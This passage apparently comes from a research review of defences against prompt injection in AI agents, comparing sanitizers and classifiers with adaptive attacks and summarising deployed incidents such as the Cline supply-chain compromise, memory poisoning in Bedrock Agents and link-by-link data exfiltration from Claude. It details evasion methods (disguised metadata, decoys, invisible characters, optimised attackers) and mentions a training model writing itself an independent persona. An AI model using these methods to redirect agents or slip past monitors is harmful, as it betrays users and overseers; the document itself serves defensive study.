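The successful attacks mostly contained no direct commands. Some described a workflow or a benchmark task and included the tool calls as structured data. Others imitated official system notices, which sound authoritative without giving a command. A third group reported a fault, such as a page that would not load, and offered a way around it. SIC looks for imperative instructions, so it left these texts unchanged, and the acting model acted on them.

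Only some of these are value attacks, in which the deputy already intends to write to a location and the adversary supplies what it writes. If a user asks for information from a web page and the attacker's text gives a false address for it, that is a value attack, because the agent was going to fetch a page anyway and the attacker supplied the address. But an attacker who supplies a workflow that ends in a message to a stranger also causes the agent to send a message in the first place. This is closer to what Rajani and colleagues call implicit influence, where the adversary decides which branch of the program runs. An agent that tracked provenance only for the arguments of its tool calls might miss this kind of attack if the arguments came from the user's own data.

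The workflow attacks are better understood as orders in another grammatical form. A person reading one in context would understand its intended effect. SIC misjudged them because its designers had defined the danger too narrowly. A broader definition might catch many of them, though Walter and colleagues expect that attacks made only of false data would also get around SIC.

### A model trained to copy everything except the injection

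Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to return untrusted text with any injection removed. DataFilter also receives the user's request, so that it can keep instructions that belong to the task.

Wang and colleagues built their training data from about 19,000 ordinary examples, each with an instruction and some data. They kept one clean copy of each example and made three contaminated copies, each with a different kind of injection placed at the beginning, the end or a random point in between. Because the filter rewrites its input, it can add unwanted text even when nobody is attacking it. Early versions sometimes continued the text after removing an injection, or repeated it endlessly. To prevent this, the researchers cut some of the training texts short, so that the model learned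 to stop where the original stopped, and added a special token to mark the end.

DataFilter did very well against fixed attacks. With GPT-4o as the acting model, no type of attack in AgentDojo succeeded more than 1.2% of the time. When there was no attack, the filter reduced the share of user tasks completed only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

Wang and colleagues then wrote attacks that addressed the filter directly, telling it either to do nothing or to treat the injected instruction as clean data. These attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time on AgentDojo and at most 1.0% of the time on a set of simpler tasks. The filter seems to rarely obey such instructions, perhaps because it was trained on tens of thousands of examples to delete instructions in the data and never carry them out.

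By contrast, the attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded in 83% of cases against DataFilter, 93% against PromptArmor and 100% without a defence. Wang and colleagues observed that successful injections were sometimes presented as a necessary step in the user's task. This exploits DataFilter's need to keep instructions that belong to the task. An earlier version of DataFilter that did not see the user's request stopped all the fixed attacks on AgentDojo, but it also deleted harmless instructions that the agent needed.

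These figures are not directly comparable with SIC's 15%. Both studies used versions of the same attack, but the version in the DataFilter study was clearly stronger. It succeeded against the undefended agent in 100% of cases, compared with 75% in the SIC study. Against PromptGuard, a small classifier, the success rates were 94% in the DataFilter study and 75% in the SIC study. The gap between 83% and 15% therefore overstates SIC's advantage, perhaps by a lot.

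### Deleting what the model pays attention to

Like known-answer detection, *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets a model follow the injection and uses this as a signal. It measures which parts of the text the model attended to and deletes them, without using what the model writes.

The program prompts Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do whatever the text says and has it generate a single token. A language model assigns each earlier token an attention weight, which indicates how much that token contributes to the next one. The model computes these weights in many parallel units called heads, which are arranged in layers. For each token in the text, PISanitizer averages the weights within each layer and uses the highest average as the token's score. In an invented example, a token has weights of 0.01 and 0.03 in one layer and 0.10 and 0.30 in another. The averages are 0.02 and 0.20,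 so its score is 0.20. Averaging all four weights would give only 0.11, and a model with dozens of uninformative layers would dilute the signal much more.

Injected words are usually adjacent, so the program smooths the scores, groups neighbouring peaks, and deletes the group with the highest peak if that peak exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times in case there are several injections. The sanitizing model's output never reaches the acting model, and an injection cannot make PISanitizer add anything to the text.

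Geng and colleagues designed PISanitizer for long documents, where other sanitizers performed poorly even against fixed attacks. In their tests, DataSentinel flagged every clean document. When they inserted a fixed injection, between 24% and 75% of attacks succeeded against PromptArmor, depending on the type of document, and up to 30% succeeded against DataFilter. At most 1% succeeded against PISanitizer.

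They also tried six adaptive attacks on a question-answering task. In each one, the attacker wanted the model to give a particular false answer.

| Adaptive attack | Success without defence | Success with PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the injection three times | 82% | 4% |
| Tell the model to do nothing during the check | 40% | 3% |
| Tell the model to disregard the check's instruction | 39% | 0% |
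| Put filler between the injected words to break up the peaks | 35% | 3% |
| Optimise extra text for effect and low attention | 62% | 0% |
| Optimise extra text for low attention only | 62% | 4% |

These are the best results against adaptive attacks for any sanitizer discussed here. Geng and colleagues attribute them to a dilemma for the attacker: an injection that a model follows readily also attracts attention, even if it orders the model to do nothing.

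The attacks were probably too weak to show whether the sanitizer can withstand an attacker who targets it. Without a defence, five of the six succeeded between 35% and 62% of the time, while a fixed attack reached 66% on the same task. The sixth, the repeated injection, reached 82%, and an optimised attack that ignored the sanitizer reached 96%. Trying to avoid detection had therefore made most of the attacks less effective even before the sanitizer was applied. Geng and colleagues also found it hard to optimise for effect and low attention together and stopped after 500 steps, but text that achieves both may still exist.

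The attacks that defeated SIC would be a natural next test. A model that checks text for instructions may miss a notice or a workflow, which may then influence the model doing the task. A false account number in a bill might be even easier to miss. The dilemma holds only if both models respond to the same features of the text, so an attacker would look for text where they respond to different ones.

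### Disguises and decoys

The firewall study by Bhagwatkar and colleagues allows a direct comparison between PromptArmor, which deletes text, and their own Sanitizer, which rewrites each tool result. Both had done extremely well against AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The researchers then ran three stages of attack on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, using each later stage only on cases where the previous one had failed.

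The first stage used a fixed attack from the benchmark. The second used seven templates that disguised the injection as harmless, trustworthy metadata, sometimes next to an obviously malicious decoy. In the third stage, a language model that knew about the defence revised the attack over ten rounds, using feedback from the defence and examples of earlier successes and failures.

| Share of all cases broken | PromptArmor | Sanitizer |
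|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Disguised injections | 64.0% | 12.5% |
| Ten rounds of revision | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor failed mostly against the disguised injections, which were only templates. Its guard may have found and deleted the decoy while leaving the real injection in place. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the Sanitizer's better result to its rewriting the text. This is plausible because a model that summarises the parts of a tool result relevant to a task may leave out strange metadata without judging it malicious.

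The third stage broke few additional cases for PromptArmor only because few were left. It broke 3.5 of the remaining 28 percentage points, or one case in eight, compared with 17.5 of the remaining 87.5 for the Sanitizer, or one in five. The cases that survived against PromptArmor were probably the hardest ones, so the difference doesn't show that the Sanitizer is weaker against revision. But the attacker had only ten rounds. A typical successful attack on SIC took more than a hundred queries, and the Sanitizer's 30% might well rise with a similar number.

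### Attackers that learn from rare successes

An automated attacker learns little from a defence that stops almost every attempt, as PromptArmor did in its original evaluation. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem in *PISmith*.

PISmith uses reinforcement learning to train a small model that writes injections. The model makes a batch of attempts, learns which ones succeeded, and becomes more likely to write similar texts. With ordinary training, the few early successes caused it to repeat a handful of wordings and stop exploring. Yin and colleagues therefore added a reward for variety that takes effect when the attempts become too similar. They also gave more weight to successes when successes are rare. If *r* is the share of attempts that succeed and falls below a threshold *τ*, each success counts

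1 + (*γ* − 1)(*τ* − *r*)/*τ*

times as much as usual. With *γ* = 5, a success counts three times as much when *r* is half the threshold, and nearly five times as much when *r* is close to zero.

They measured the effect of these changes on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore injections. It is not a sanitizer, but the comparison shows how much a result can depend on the attacker. Across 13 sets of tasks, hand-written attacks succeeded 4 to 7% of the time, and an attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 5% of the time. PISmith succeeded 87% of the time with one attempt and almost always within ten attempts, although it had trained on only 100 examples from one of the 13 sets. A researcher who tested only ordinary reinforcement learning could have reported that the defence withstood an adaptive attack.

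Yin and colleagues also used PISmith against PromptArmor, DataFilter, DataSentinel and four other defences, with a small Qwen3 model as the acting model. No defence combined low attack success with good performance on ordinary tasks. Defences that left the acting model useful were easy to break, and those that resisted attacks better also blocked much harmless text.

Training the attacker more can also change the result against the same target. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time against GPT-5-nano, which OpenAI had trained to resist injections. PISmith succeeded in 24% of cases with one attempt and 38% within ten. After PISmith was trained on a wider range of tasks, it succeeded in 52% of cases with one attempt and 75% within ten.

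Repeated attempts helped the attacker less than they would have if the attempts were independent. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 94% of the time, but the actual rate was 38%. Some cases were evidently easy to break, while nearly everything this attacker wrote failed on others. However, an attacker that learns from a wider range of tasks can break cases that had seemed safe.

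Reported attack success rates against PromptArmor vary widely. Shi and colleagues reported 0.34% for their automated search, Bhagwatkar and colleagues 75.5% for their three-stage attack, and Wang and colleagues 93% for their genetic algorithm. The tests used different tasks, and Wang and colleagues had to rebuild PromptArmor with a modified prompt because its developers had not released their code. But the rebuilt version did nearly as well as the original against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, so it is hard to attribute differences this large to implementation alone.

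### Which failure was it?

Most of these studies record whether the attacker's task was carried out, which does not show how the sanitizer failed. PISmith's attacker, for example, receives feedback only on whether the final answer achieved its goal. It could exploit any of the three failures, and the results would not show which one.

The signature word in the DataFlip experiment gives the clearest evidence that a sanitizer obeyed. The test is easy to run, and researchers could adapt it to any sanitizer that writes text. SIC's planted order detects one kind of obedience while the agent is running, but it does not detect misjudgement. The evidence suggests that DataFilter misjudged the injections, because orders addressed to the filter failed and injections that posed as part of the task succeeded. The disguised metadata in the firewall study probably worked the same way, although Bhagwatkar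 and colleagues did not test this separately.

The failure that best fits the confused deputy analysis is well documented for known-answer detection, whose detector is supposed to follow injections. The evidence that it explains other sanitizers' failures is much weaker. A sanitizer that almost never obeys injected instructions might still fail in most cases against a determined attacker.

No study here cleanly isolates the failure in which sanitized text contains only factual claims but still misleads the acting model. To isolate it, researchers could take each text that got past the sanitizer, have a person delete any remaining request or suggestion of an action, and run the acting model again. If the attack still worked, the factual claims alone must have misled the model. AgentDojo's usual attacker's goals, such as sending money to a stranger, are not ideal for this test because they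 typically require an action the user did not ask for. A better test would be an email that gives a false account number for a bill the user wants to pay. The sanitizer would find nothing to remove unless it could check the number independently.

Removing more text does not always work either, because agents often need instructions they find during a task. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built 89 tasks for command-line agents in which the user's request leaves out essential information. This information is in a file or another place where the agent is likely to look, next to an irrelevant instruction. When the researchers tried six defences against prompt injection, the agents followed fewer irrelevant instructions but also missed information they needed.

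Without any added defence, Claude Opus 4.7, after seeing the missing information, solved 77% of the tasks it could otherwise solve, and it ignored 94% of the irrelevant instructions. GPT-5.5 used the information more often (85%) but ignored only 27% of the irrelevant instructions. A model can therefore be fairly good at both using the information it needs and ignoring irrelevant instructions. But these instructions were harmless, and nobody had optimised them to look like part of the task. Injections got past DataFilter because they had been optimised that way.

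## Sanitizers that cannot follow instructions

Adaptive attacks defeated some sanitizers because they obeyed the attacker's text, and others because they misjudged it. Researchers can measure how much obedience matters by testing a sanitizer that cannot follow instructions. If obedience is the main cause of failure, such a sanitizer should stop nearly all attacks and fail only when it misclassifies text. Two recent designs of this kind, CommandSans and SONAR, did very well in their developers' tests. But strong attacks have evaded other classifiers about as often as they have defeated instruction-following sanitizers, so obedience is probably not the main cause.

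### Sanitizers caught obeying

*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence and found that the paraphraser carried out the injected task itself in 82.7% of cases. The acting model never saw the injection in those cases, so the attack success rate was low. That low rate depends on the paraphraser having no tools.

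In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) describe prompting a stronger model, GPT-4, to mark every instruction to an AI in a text. One email told any reader looking for instructions to skip a certain passage, and GPT-4 returned the email with nothing marked. This single example doesn't show how often GPT-4 would obey such instructions.

### A tagger trained on ordinary instructions

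CommandSans does the same job with a small BERT-family model, which cannot write new text. The model labels each token as part of an instruction to an AI or not, and a program deletes the instruction tokens.

The tagger is meant to delete all instructions to an AI, so it does not have to judge whether they are malicious. It leaves instructions to people alone. In one training example, an email asks its human recipient for a payment and gives an order to the recipient's email assistant, and only the order counts as an instruction. A request for payment addressed to the user should therefore survive, whether it is a real bill from a rental company or a forged one.

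To train the tagger, Das and colleagues had GPT-4 label 4,000 ordinary texts from two public collections, one of instructions with answers and one of tool-use examples. These texts contain many instructions to AI systems, so the researchers didn't need to collect attacks. When they checked samples of 100 texts by hand, they found errors in fewer than 5% on average.

Attacks still influenced the design indirectly. One of the two worked examples in GPT-4's labelling prompt was an AgentDojo-style injection, and the researchers monitored candidate models on AgentDojo texts during development. AgentDojo is therefore not a fully independent test of CommandSans. They also trained a second version with 5,431 synthetic tool results that did contain injections, and added random characters to the training texts.

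### Results on fixed attacks

The table gives results on AgentDojo with one fixed attack. The last two columns show the share of user tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Acting model | Attack success, no defence | CommandSans | Second version | Tasks completed, no defence | CommandSans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 69.1% | 74.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
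| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 79.4% | 68.0% |

Das and colleagues report no significant loss of usefulness, but with Gemini the agent completed 11 fewer of the 97 tasks when it used the tagger. Some of this drop may be chance. GPT-4o completed five more tasks with the tagger than without it, and that gain was probably chance, since deleting text is unlikely to improve an agent's performance.

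The averages also obscure GPT-4o's results on the travel tasks, where CommandSans raised attack success from 11% to 22% and lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 64% to 39%. The second version brought attack success back to 11%.

The tagger's effectiveness seems to depend heavily on what it is trained to find. The researchers trained a similar model to find malicious injections instead of instructions to an AI. This model also could not follow instructions, but it reduced attack success only to 21.9% with GPT-4o and did not reduce it with Claude. The two models had different training data, which could also explain the difference.

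On BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, tables, news and code, CommandSans cut attack success from 57.1% to 13.8%. The second version cut it only to 26.5%, although it was trained on injections. Neither helped much on questions about code, where attack success fell from 35.5% to 33% at best. The tagger removed the instructions there but left the malicious code that came with them.

### Human attackers against CommandSans

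Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack an email agent protected by CommandSans. Participants could place one email in the user's inbox and tried to make the agent leak a summary or send a message of their choice. They had the source code but not the tagger's weights. After each attempt, they saw which words the tagger had deleted, and they could switch the defence off to check whether an attack worked without it.

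Of 360 submissions, about 34% worked without a defence and 2.8%, or about ten emails, worked against CommandSans. The successful attacks used two strategies. One inserted punctuation into key words, so that the tagger received unfamiliar tokens while the acting model could still read the message. The other, used in a single submission, presented the attacker's goal as compliance rules from a third party.

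The second version would have let through 1.7% of the submissions. It stopped the punctuation attacks but not the compliance rules. The researchers trained it after the contest, with these attacks in mind, so its result does not measure how well it would resist attackers who could adapt to it.

These percentages are shares of all submissions, including early failures. An attacker needs only one email that works, because they can send it to many users. By that standard, the participants broke CommandSans, although they had to work much harder than against the undefended agent.

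Pai (2026) points out in *PARSE* that nobody seems to have tested CommandSans on injections written as ordinary professional prose. Sanitizers that do follow instructions also struggle with such injections. Pai hid them in real company filings, regulations and medical abstracts, and built a sanitizer from several language model calls. The sanitizer reduced attack success from 25.4% to 15.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

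### SONAR and the sentence that does not fit

SONAR, the defence that Datta and colleagues propose, compares each sentence of the untrusted text with the user's request, which CommandSans does not use. SONAR makes the comparison with a small natural language inference model, which takes two sentences and estimates the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

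Let *I* be the user's request and *Sᵢ* a sentence from the text. SONAR computes two numbers:

- *aᵢ* is the probability that *I* implies *Sᵢ* minus the probability that *I* contradicts *Sᵢ*.
- *cᵢ* is the probability that *Sᵢ* contradicts *I*.

An ordinary fact in a document should have values near zero for both, since a request for a summary neither implies nor contradicts it. An order to drop the summary and do something else should have a low *aᵢ* and a high *cᵢ*. SONAR adds these into a suspicion score,

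*qᵢ* = z(*cᵢ*) + z(−*aᵢ*),

where z converts a value into standard deviations above the average for that text. This makes the test relative. If the sentences of a technical manual have an average *cᵢ* of 0.01, one with 0.20 stands out, although a fixed threshold of 0.50 would miss it.

SONAR then removes text in three steps:

1. It picks as "seeds" all sentences whose *qᵢ* is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If there are none, it picks the one with the highest score. It also picks any sentence that the model classifies as a command.
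2. It extends the removal to neighbouring sentences that fit the request poorly.
3. It links adjacent sentences in a graph if one strongly implies the other, and removes those closely linked to a seed, up to two links away.

The later steps matter because an injection often has several sentences. When Datta and colleagues removed only the seeds, the success rate of attacks that first dismiss the user's task rose from 1.4% to 25.5%.

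SONAR always removes at least one sentence, which reduced performance on clean texts by 4.3 percentage points on average. This rule may also explain some of SONAR's success. In AlpacaFarm, one of the main test sets, the untrusted text averaged 2.2 sentences without an attack and 3.2 with the simplest attack. No value in a group of three or fewer can be 1.5 standard deviations above the group's average, so in such short texts SONAR chooses seeds only by the highest score and the command check. The researchers found that changing the thresholds made no difference to the results. They attribute this to a wide gap between the scores of injected and harmless sentences, but short texts could also be part of the reason.

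SONAR also did well on BIPIA, where the injection can appear anywhere in the text. The table shows attack success rates.

| Task | No defence | PromptArmor | DataFilter | SONAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 32.5% | 36.5% | 22.5% | 2.0% |
| Code | 83.0% | 78.5% | 40.5% | 15.0% |
| Question answering | 26.5% | 19.0% | 17.5% | 2.0% |
| Summaries | 32.0% | 30.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% |

These results appear to clearly favor the sanitizer that cannot follow instructions, but PromptArmor depends heavily on its guard model, and the guard in the study's speed tests had only 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 might have done much better as the guard. The study also did not test agents with tools. An agent that pays bills, for example, needs to read requests for payment, which SONAR's command check might remove.

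### Optimised attacks on SONAR

Datta and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on AlpacaFarm. They optimised extra tokens to make each injected sentence seem less contradictory, repeated the injection three times, and mixed its parts with sentences that fitted the user's request. None succeeded more than 2.4% of the time. In the same study, DataSentinel, the known-answer detector that follows instructions, caught all the injections without extra tokens but missed 96.5% of them when 20 optimised tokens were added.

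The contrast is less informative than it looks, because the two optimised attacks had different aims. The attack on DataSentinel targeted the detector's whole decision, while the one on SONAR targeted only *cᵢ*. The researchers attribute the SONAR attack's failure to *aᵢ* and the command check, which still flagged the injection. But an attacker who knows the whole system, as they assume, would try to lower all three signals together. An obvious decoy might also help the attacker, since one extreme score raises the average and the standard deviation and could hide a milder sentence elsewhere.

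### Evading trained classifiers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers more thoroughly in *The Attacker Moves Second*, running their genetic algorithm against four filters that label text as safe or unsafe. Three were fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against two of these, from Protect AI and Meta, and 71% of the time against the third, PIGuard. It also succeeded more than 90% of the time against the fourth filter, Model Armor, a Google product whose design is not public.

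None of the BERT-type classifiers could have obeyed the attacker. Many of the successful texts did not look like attempts to override the user. One, a note about a company policy, made an extra, harmful step sound like part of the user's task. Nasr and colleagues argue that a classifier cannot flag such texts, especially out of context, without also flagging many harmless ones. However, the search had access to each classifier's confidence score, which showed whether a failed attempt had come close. A developer can hide that score, but an attacker with a copy of a public classifier can compute it.

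Attackers can also change how the text is encoded. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, studied Laya, a BERT-type model that reads a text and chooses between named options. Inserting an invisible character after every letter made a fine-tuned version lose 72% of its correct answers. Ordinary code can undo much of this damage. Across a group of such tricks, a program that standardised characters and removed invisible ones reduced the average loss from 34.9% to 1.5%.

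### Steering a model that writes nothing

Laya also shows that a model can act as if it obeys without being able to write. Khan and P added sentences telling the public version of Laya to choose a particular wrong option, and in one group of tests it did so for 59% of the texts it had previously classified correctly. They then varied the sentences to find out why:

- A command that did not name an option worked only 5% of the time.
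- A casual mention of the option's name worked 40% of the time.
- A statement that the option was *not* the answer still worked 32% of the time.

This version of Laya was evidently matching words in the text to the names of the options, so its errors were misclassifications. A fine-tuned version followed the negated statement 3% of the time, the casual mention 14% of the time, and the most effective of one set of five commands 37% of the time. The fine-tuned version was better at understanding sentences, and its mistakes looked more like following instructions.

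Laya, which is not a sanitizer, takes the names of its options as input along with the text. CommandSans has fixed labels that do not appear in its input, so the same trick would not transfer directly. But a developer who used a model like Laya to choose between "clean" and "contaminated" might be vulnerable to the trick.

Khan and P also wrote a sanitizer made of fixed rules, which is even less able to follow instructions. They designed it around some groups of attacks and set others aside for testing. It reduced the success of the attacks it was designed for by 72%, but reduced the success of new injected sentences by only 27%. When an attacker could choose the best of 34 new attacks for each text, 84% of texts were vulnerable, compared with 87% without the sanitizer.

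### Does removing obedience help?

A sanitizer that cannot follow instructions fails differently from one that can. The DataFlip attack, for example, needs a detector that carries out a conditional instruction, which a token tagger cannot do. Nasr and colleagues found a similar weakness in MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a harmless task and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON, and 95% once the attacker knew how MELON worked and could make the injection depend on the task.

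It is much less clear that removing a sanitizer's ability to follow instructions lowers its failure rate. The DataFilter and SIC studies provide the best comparisons, each attacking several defences with a single genetic algorithm. In both, the sanitizers that could follow instructions did at least as well as PromptGuard, a classifier that could not.

CommandSans and SONAR might do better than PromptGuard, since they look for different things, but neither was tested against a comparable search for attacks in these studies. Their low failure rates come from a contest with 360 emails and from an optimiser that attacked one of three signals. The acting models, attacker's goals and numbers of attempts also differ too much for a ranking. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing defences even within their own study, because they followed each defence's original test procedure.

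Some attacks are likely to get past both kinds of sanitizer. *PIArena* finds that when the attacker's task matches the user's, such as answering the same question, an injection can consist only of false information. For example, a false account number in a bill is not an instruction to an AI, and it does not contradict a request to pay the bill.

To test directly how much the ability to follow instructions weakens a sanitizer, researchers could compare two sanitizers that do the same job and face the same attacks but differ mainly in that ability. Das and colleagues already have a suitable pair in GPT-4, which labelled their training data, and the tagger they trained on those labels. Searching equally hard for attacks that work against each would show how much of GPT-4's failure rate disappears when the sanitizer cannot follow instructions.

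## What deployed systems show

Benchmarks test agents on simulated accounts, but real products connect them to live accounts, stored memories and other software that relies on their output. Each connection can give untrusted text more influence. The published cases include a few actual attacks and many more demonstrations by security researchers. In several cases, the attacker had no sanitizer to get past because the surrounding software treated all the model's output as authorised.

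### A payment tool with no check on the payee

Many developers build agents on a framework, which supplies the code that runs a tool when the model requests it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public source code of three: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. It found that, by default, none of the three uses ordinary code to check the values in each tool request against a fixed policy and refuse requests that violate it before the tool runs.

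LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all control which tools an agent has. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the requested tool by name and run it with the model's arguments. They may use a schema to describe the arguments, but the schema covers only their form, such as whether an amount is a number. Stripe's toolkit also lets the developer limit which actions are permitted and what the access key can do. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and other details that the model chose.

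Mellafe Zuvic then tested LangChain with a simulated merchant account, using a fixed output to stand in for a hijacked model. The output was a request to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change, and a companion test on LlamaIndex gave the same result. The finding about Stripe comes only from reading the code and does not cover any checks on Stripe's own servers.

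Permission to use a payment tool allows payments to both the rental car company and the attacker. The two requests use the same tool with arguments of the right type, and only the account number differs. Similarly, the home files license in Hardy's story let the compiler write to any file in its directory. The "capability gates" in the paper's title are lists of permitted tools, not capabilities in Hardy's sense. A capability in his sense for paying one particular account would supply the missing check, because it would specify the payee as well as permit the payment.

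The paper also presents ScopeGate, a program that blocks any request outside a policy the operator has written. It blocked the same change of account, all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised requests from a model that was told the reason for each refusal and tried again. It allowed all ten harmless requests in the main control test. But the operator has to list the permitted accounts in advance, without relying on any model's output. If the rental company's account number appeared only in the email, ScopeGate would block payment of the real bill too.

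These results show how the frameworks handle a harmful request from a model, but not how often such requests occur. Mellafe Zuvic does not call the gap a vulnerability in the frameworks, because they leave authorisation to the developers who use them. Developers can add a policy check or human approval, but the audit does not show how many do.

### Deputies that obeyed the wrong person

Quarkslab, a security company, built a demonstration medical assistant without such a check. One of its tools could fetch any patient's record by number. When a logged-in patient asked for someone else's record, the assistant provided it. After Quarkslab told the model to serve only the logged-in patient, the direct request failed, but a hidden passage in a file still got the assistant to provide another patient's record.

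Quarkslab fixed the problem in the tool, which now compares the requested number with the logged-in patient's. A simpler version takes no number and always returns the logged-in patient's record. Either change works even if an attacker thoroughly confuses the model.

An actual attack on Meta's AI support bot had a similar cause. In June 2026, Willison reported that hackers had asked the bot to link new email addresses to other people's Instagram accounts, and it did. The bot had Meta's authority to change how owners recover their accounts, and it misused that authority. The attack fits Karp's narrow definition of a confused deputy better than most prompt injections do, because the hackers named a resource that was not theirs. It was hardly a prompt injection itself, since the instructions came from the bot's user. A sanitizer would not have helped, because there was no outside text to clean.

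The table lists four further cases from Willison's posts in 2026.

| System | Who reported it | Kind of case | Authority misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, a coding agent | Adnan Khan | Disclosure, then an actual attack | Running commands, then publishing software |
| Snowflake's Cortex agent | PromptArmor, a security company | Demonstration | Running commands without approval |
| Claude's chat service | Ayush Paul | Demonstration | Reading stored memories and fetching web pages |
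| Copilot for Word | Håkon Måløy | Demonstration | Editing the user's documents |

The Cline attack shows how a hijacked agent can give an attacker permissions that the agent lacks. Cline's developers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to sort problem reports, which anyone could post. The agent could run commands, and its prompt included each report's title, so an outsider could put instructions in a title. The agent had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared a cache of software packages with the nightly release process, which had that access. An attacker could use the agent to plant files in the cache that would expose the credentials when the release process loaded them.

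Khan reported this to Cline, which did not respond promptly. An anonymous attacker then published an altered version of the product. The alteration only installed another agent, though it could have done much more harm. The release process was a second confused deputy, for reasons that did not depend on a language model. Labels on the cached files would have shown that a job open to outsiders had written them.

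Paul's demonstration defeated a safeguard that did not depend on a model's judgement. To stop Claude from putting private facts into a web address, Anthropic let it visit only addresses that came from the user, from a search or from a page it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following links. The rule permitted every address, but each choice among 26 links could reveal up to 4.7 bits of information. The rule checked where an address came from but not which private facts had led Claude to choose it, much as explicit provenance tracking misses implicit influence. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links on fetched pages.

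### The National Cyber Security Centre's position

In a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, arguing that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but not a language model. David C therefore advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a lasting risk, and says that a language model may not suit a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

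David C therefore recommends that designers assume the worst case, that an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. David C advises them to concentrate on limiting actions with safeguards that do not use a language model, instead of just trying to keep malicious text out. David C also endorses a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is close to explicit provenance tracking and has the same drawback. An agent that has read the rental company's email could no longer pay the bill, because the company has no permission to pay from the user's account.

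The cases above support most of this advice, but "inherently confusable" describes the model better than the whole system. Quarkslab's repaired tool will not return another patient's record even if the model is completely confused. The phrase fits the whole system better when the user wants outside text to influence the action, as with the account number in a bill, because the tool then cannot rely on a simple comparison with the user's identity.

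SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many unprotected websites. Developers are now adding language models to most kinds of application, and according to the post, a similar wave of breaches could follow.

### When a summary becomes an instruction

A model's summary of outside text can gain more trust than the text itself. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, from October 2025, demonstrates this with a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents. The researchers turned on its memory and kept its default prompts, but did not enable Bedrock Guardrails, its optional protection against such attacks. The attack worked as follows:

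1. The user asked the assistant to read a web page that contained hidden instructions. The page entered the conversation as a tool result.
2. The assistant gave a normal answer, because the hidden instructions were meant for a later step.
3. At the end of the session, a model summarised the conversation, including the page. Forged markers made the hidden instructions look like part of the summariser's own instructions.
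4. The summariser included the attacker's instructions in the summary under an invented topic, and the service stored the summary in memory.
5. When the user returned days later, the service placed the summary in the agent's system instructions. The agent booked a trip as requested and silently sent the booking details to the attacker.

The text gained trusted status between steps 3 and 5. In step 3 it was still in a field for tool results, although the forged markers disguised this. The summary no longer showed which parts came from the web page, and the service then gave all of it the same authority as system instructions. Developers can keep such summaries as memories for up to 365 days, so one visit to a hostile page could affect many later sessions.

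This case is the closest one here to a self-sanitizing model acting as a confused deputy. The summariser was allowed to write text that the agent would trust, and it followed instructions in the text it was supposed to summarise. It had the same power as a sanitizer that rewrites its input, though it was not designed as one.

Amazon told Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 that customers can easily prevent the attack by enabling Guardrails with the prompt-attack policy. Unit 42 agrees that the built-in protections can stop this particular attack, and does not call it a vulnerability in Bedrock. Palo Alto Networks sells a competing product, so it has some interest in presenting the wider problem as unsolved.

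Copilot for Word can pass on instructions in a similar way. In Måløy's demonstration, hidden instructions in a source document made Copilot alter the user's draft and copy the instructions into it. If someone then used that draft as a source for another document, the instructions could spread again without the original file. The second user would have little reason to distrust a colleague's document. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication, but no measure so far covers the whole class of attack.

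A summary can also contain unwanted instructions without an attacker. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a model in training had summarised its work to save space and added instructions for itself to adopt an independent persona. OpenAI saw no effect on the model's behaviour, and a later summary omitted the instructions. This was extremely rare and happened in a different training run from the one that produced the released model. A sanitizer that checks only outside text would have missed these instructions because the model wrote them itself.

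### Keeping untrusted text from the approver

In *Same Model, Different Hat*, McCauley and Schulz (2025) found that a single injection could mislead both a model and the guardrail checking its inputs. The guardrail came from a safety framework OpenAI had released. Some developers now try to keep the attacker's text away from the model that approves actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, itself a language model, that approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. If a file contains an instruction to upload passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier sees an upload that the user did not ask for, but not the file. Leaving out the explanations also prevents the agent from persuading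 the classifier to make a bad decision.

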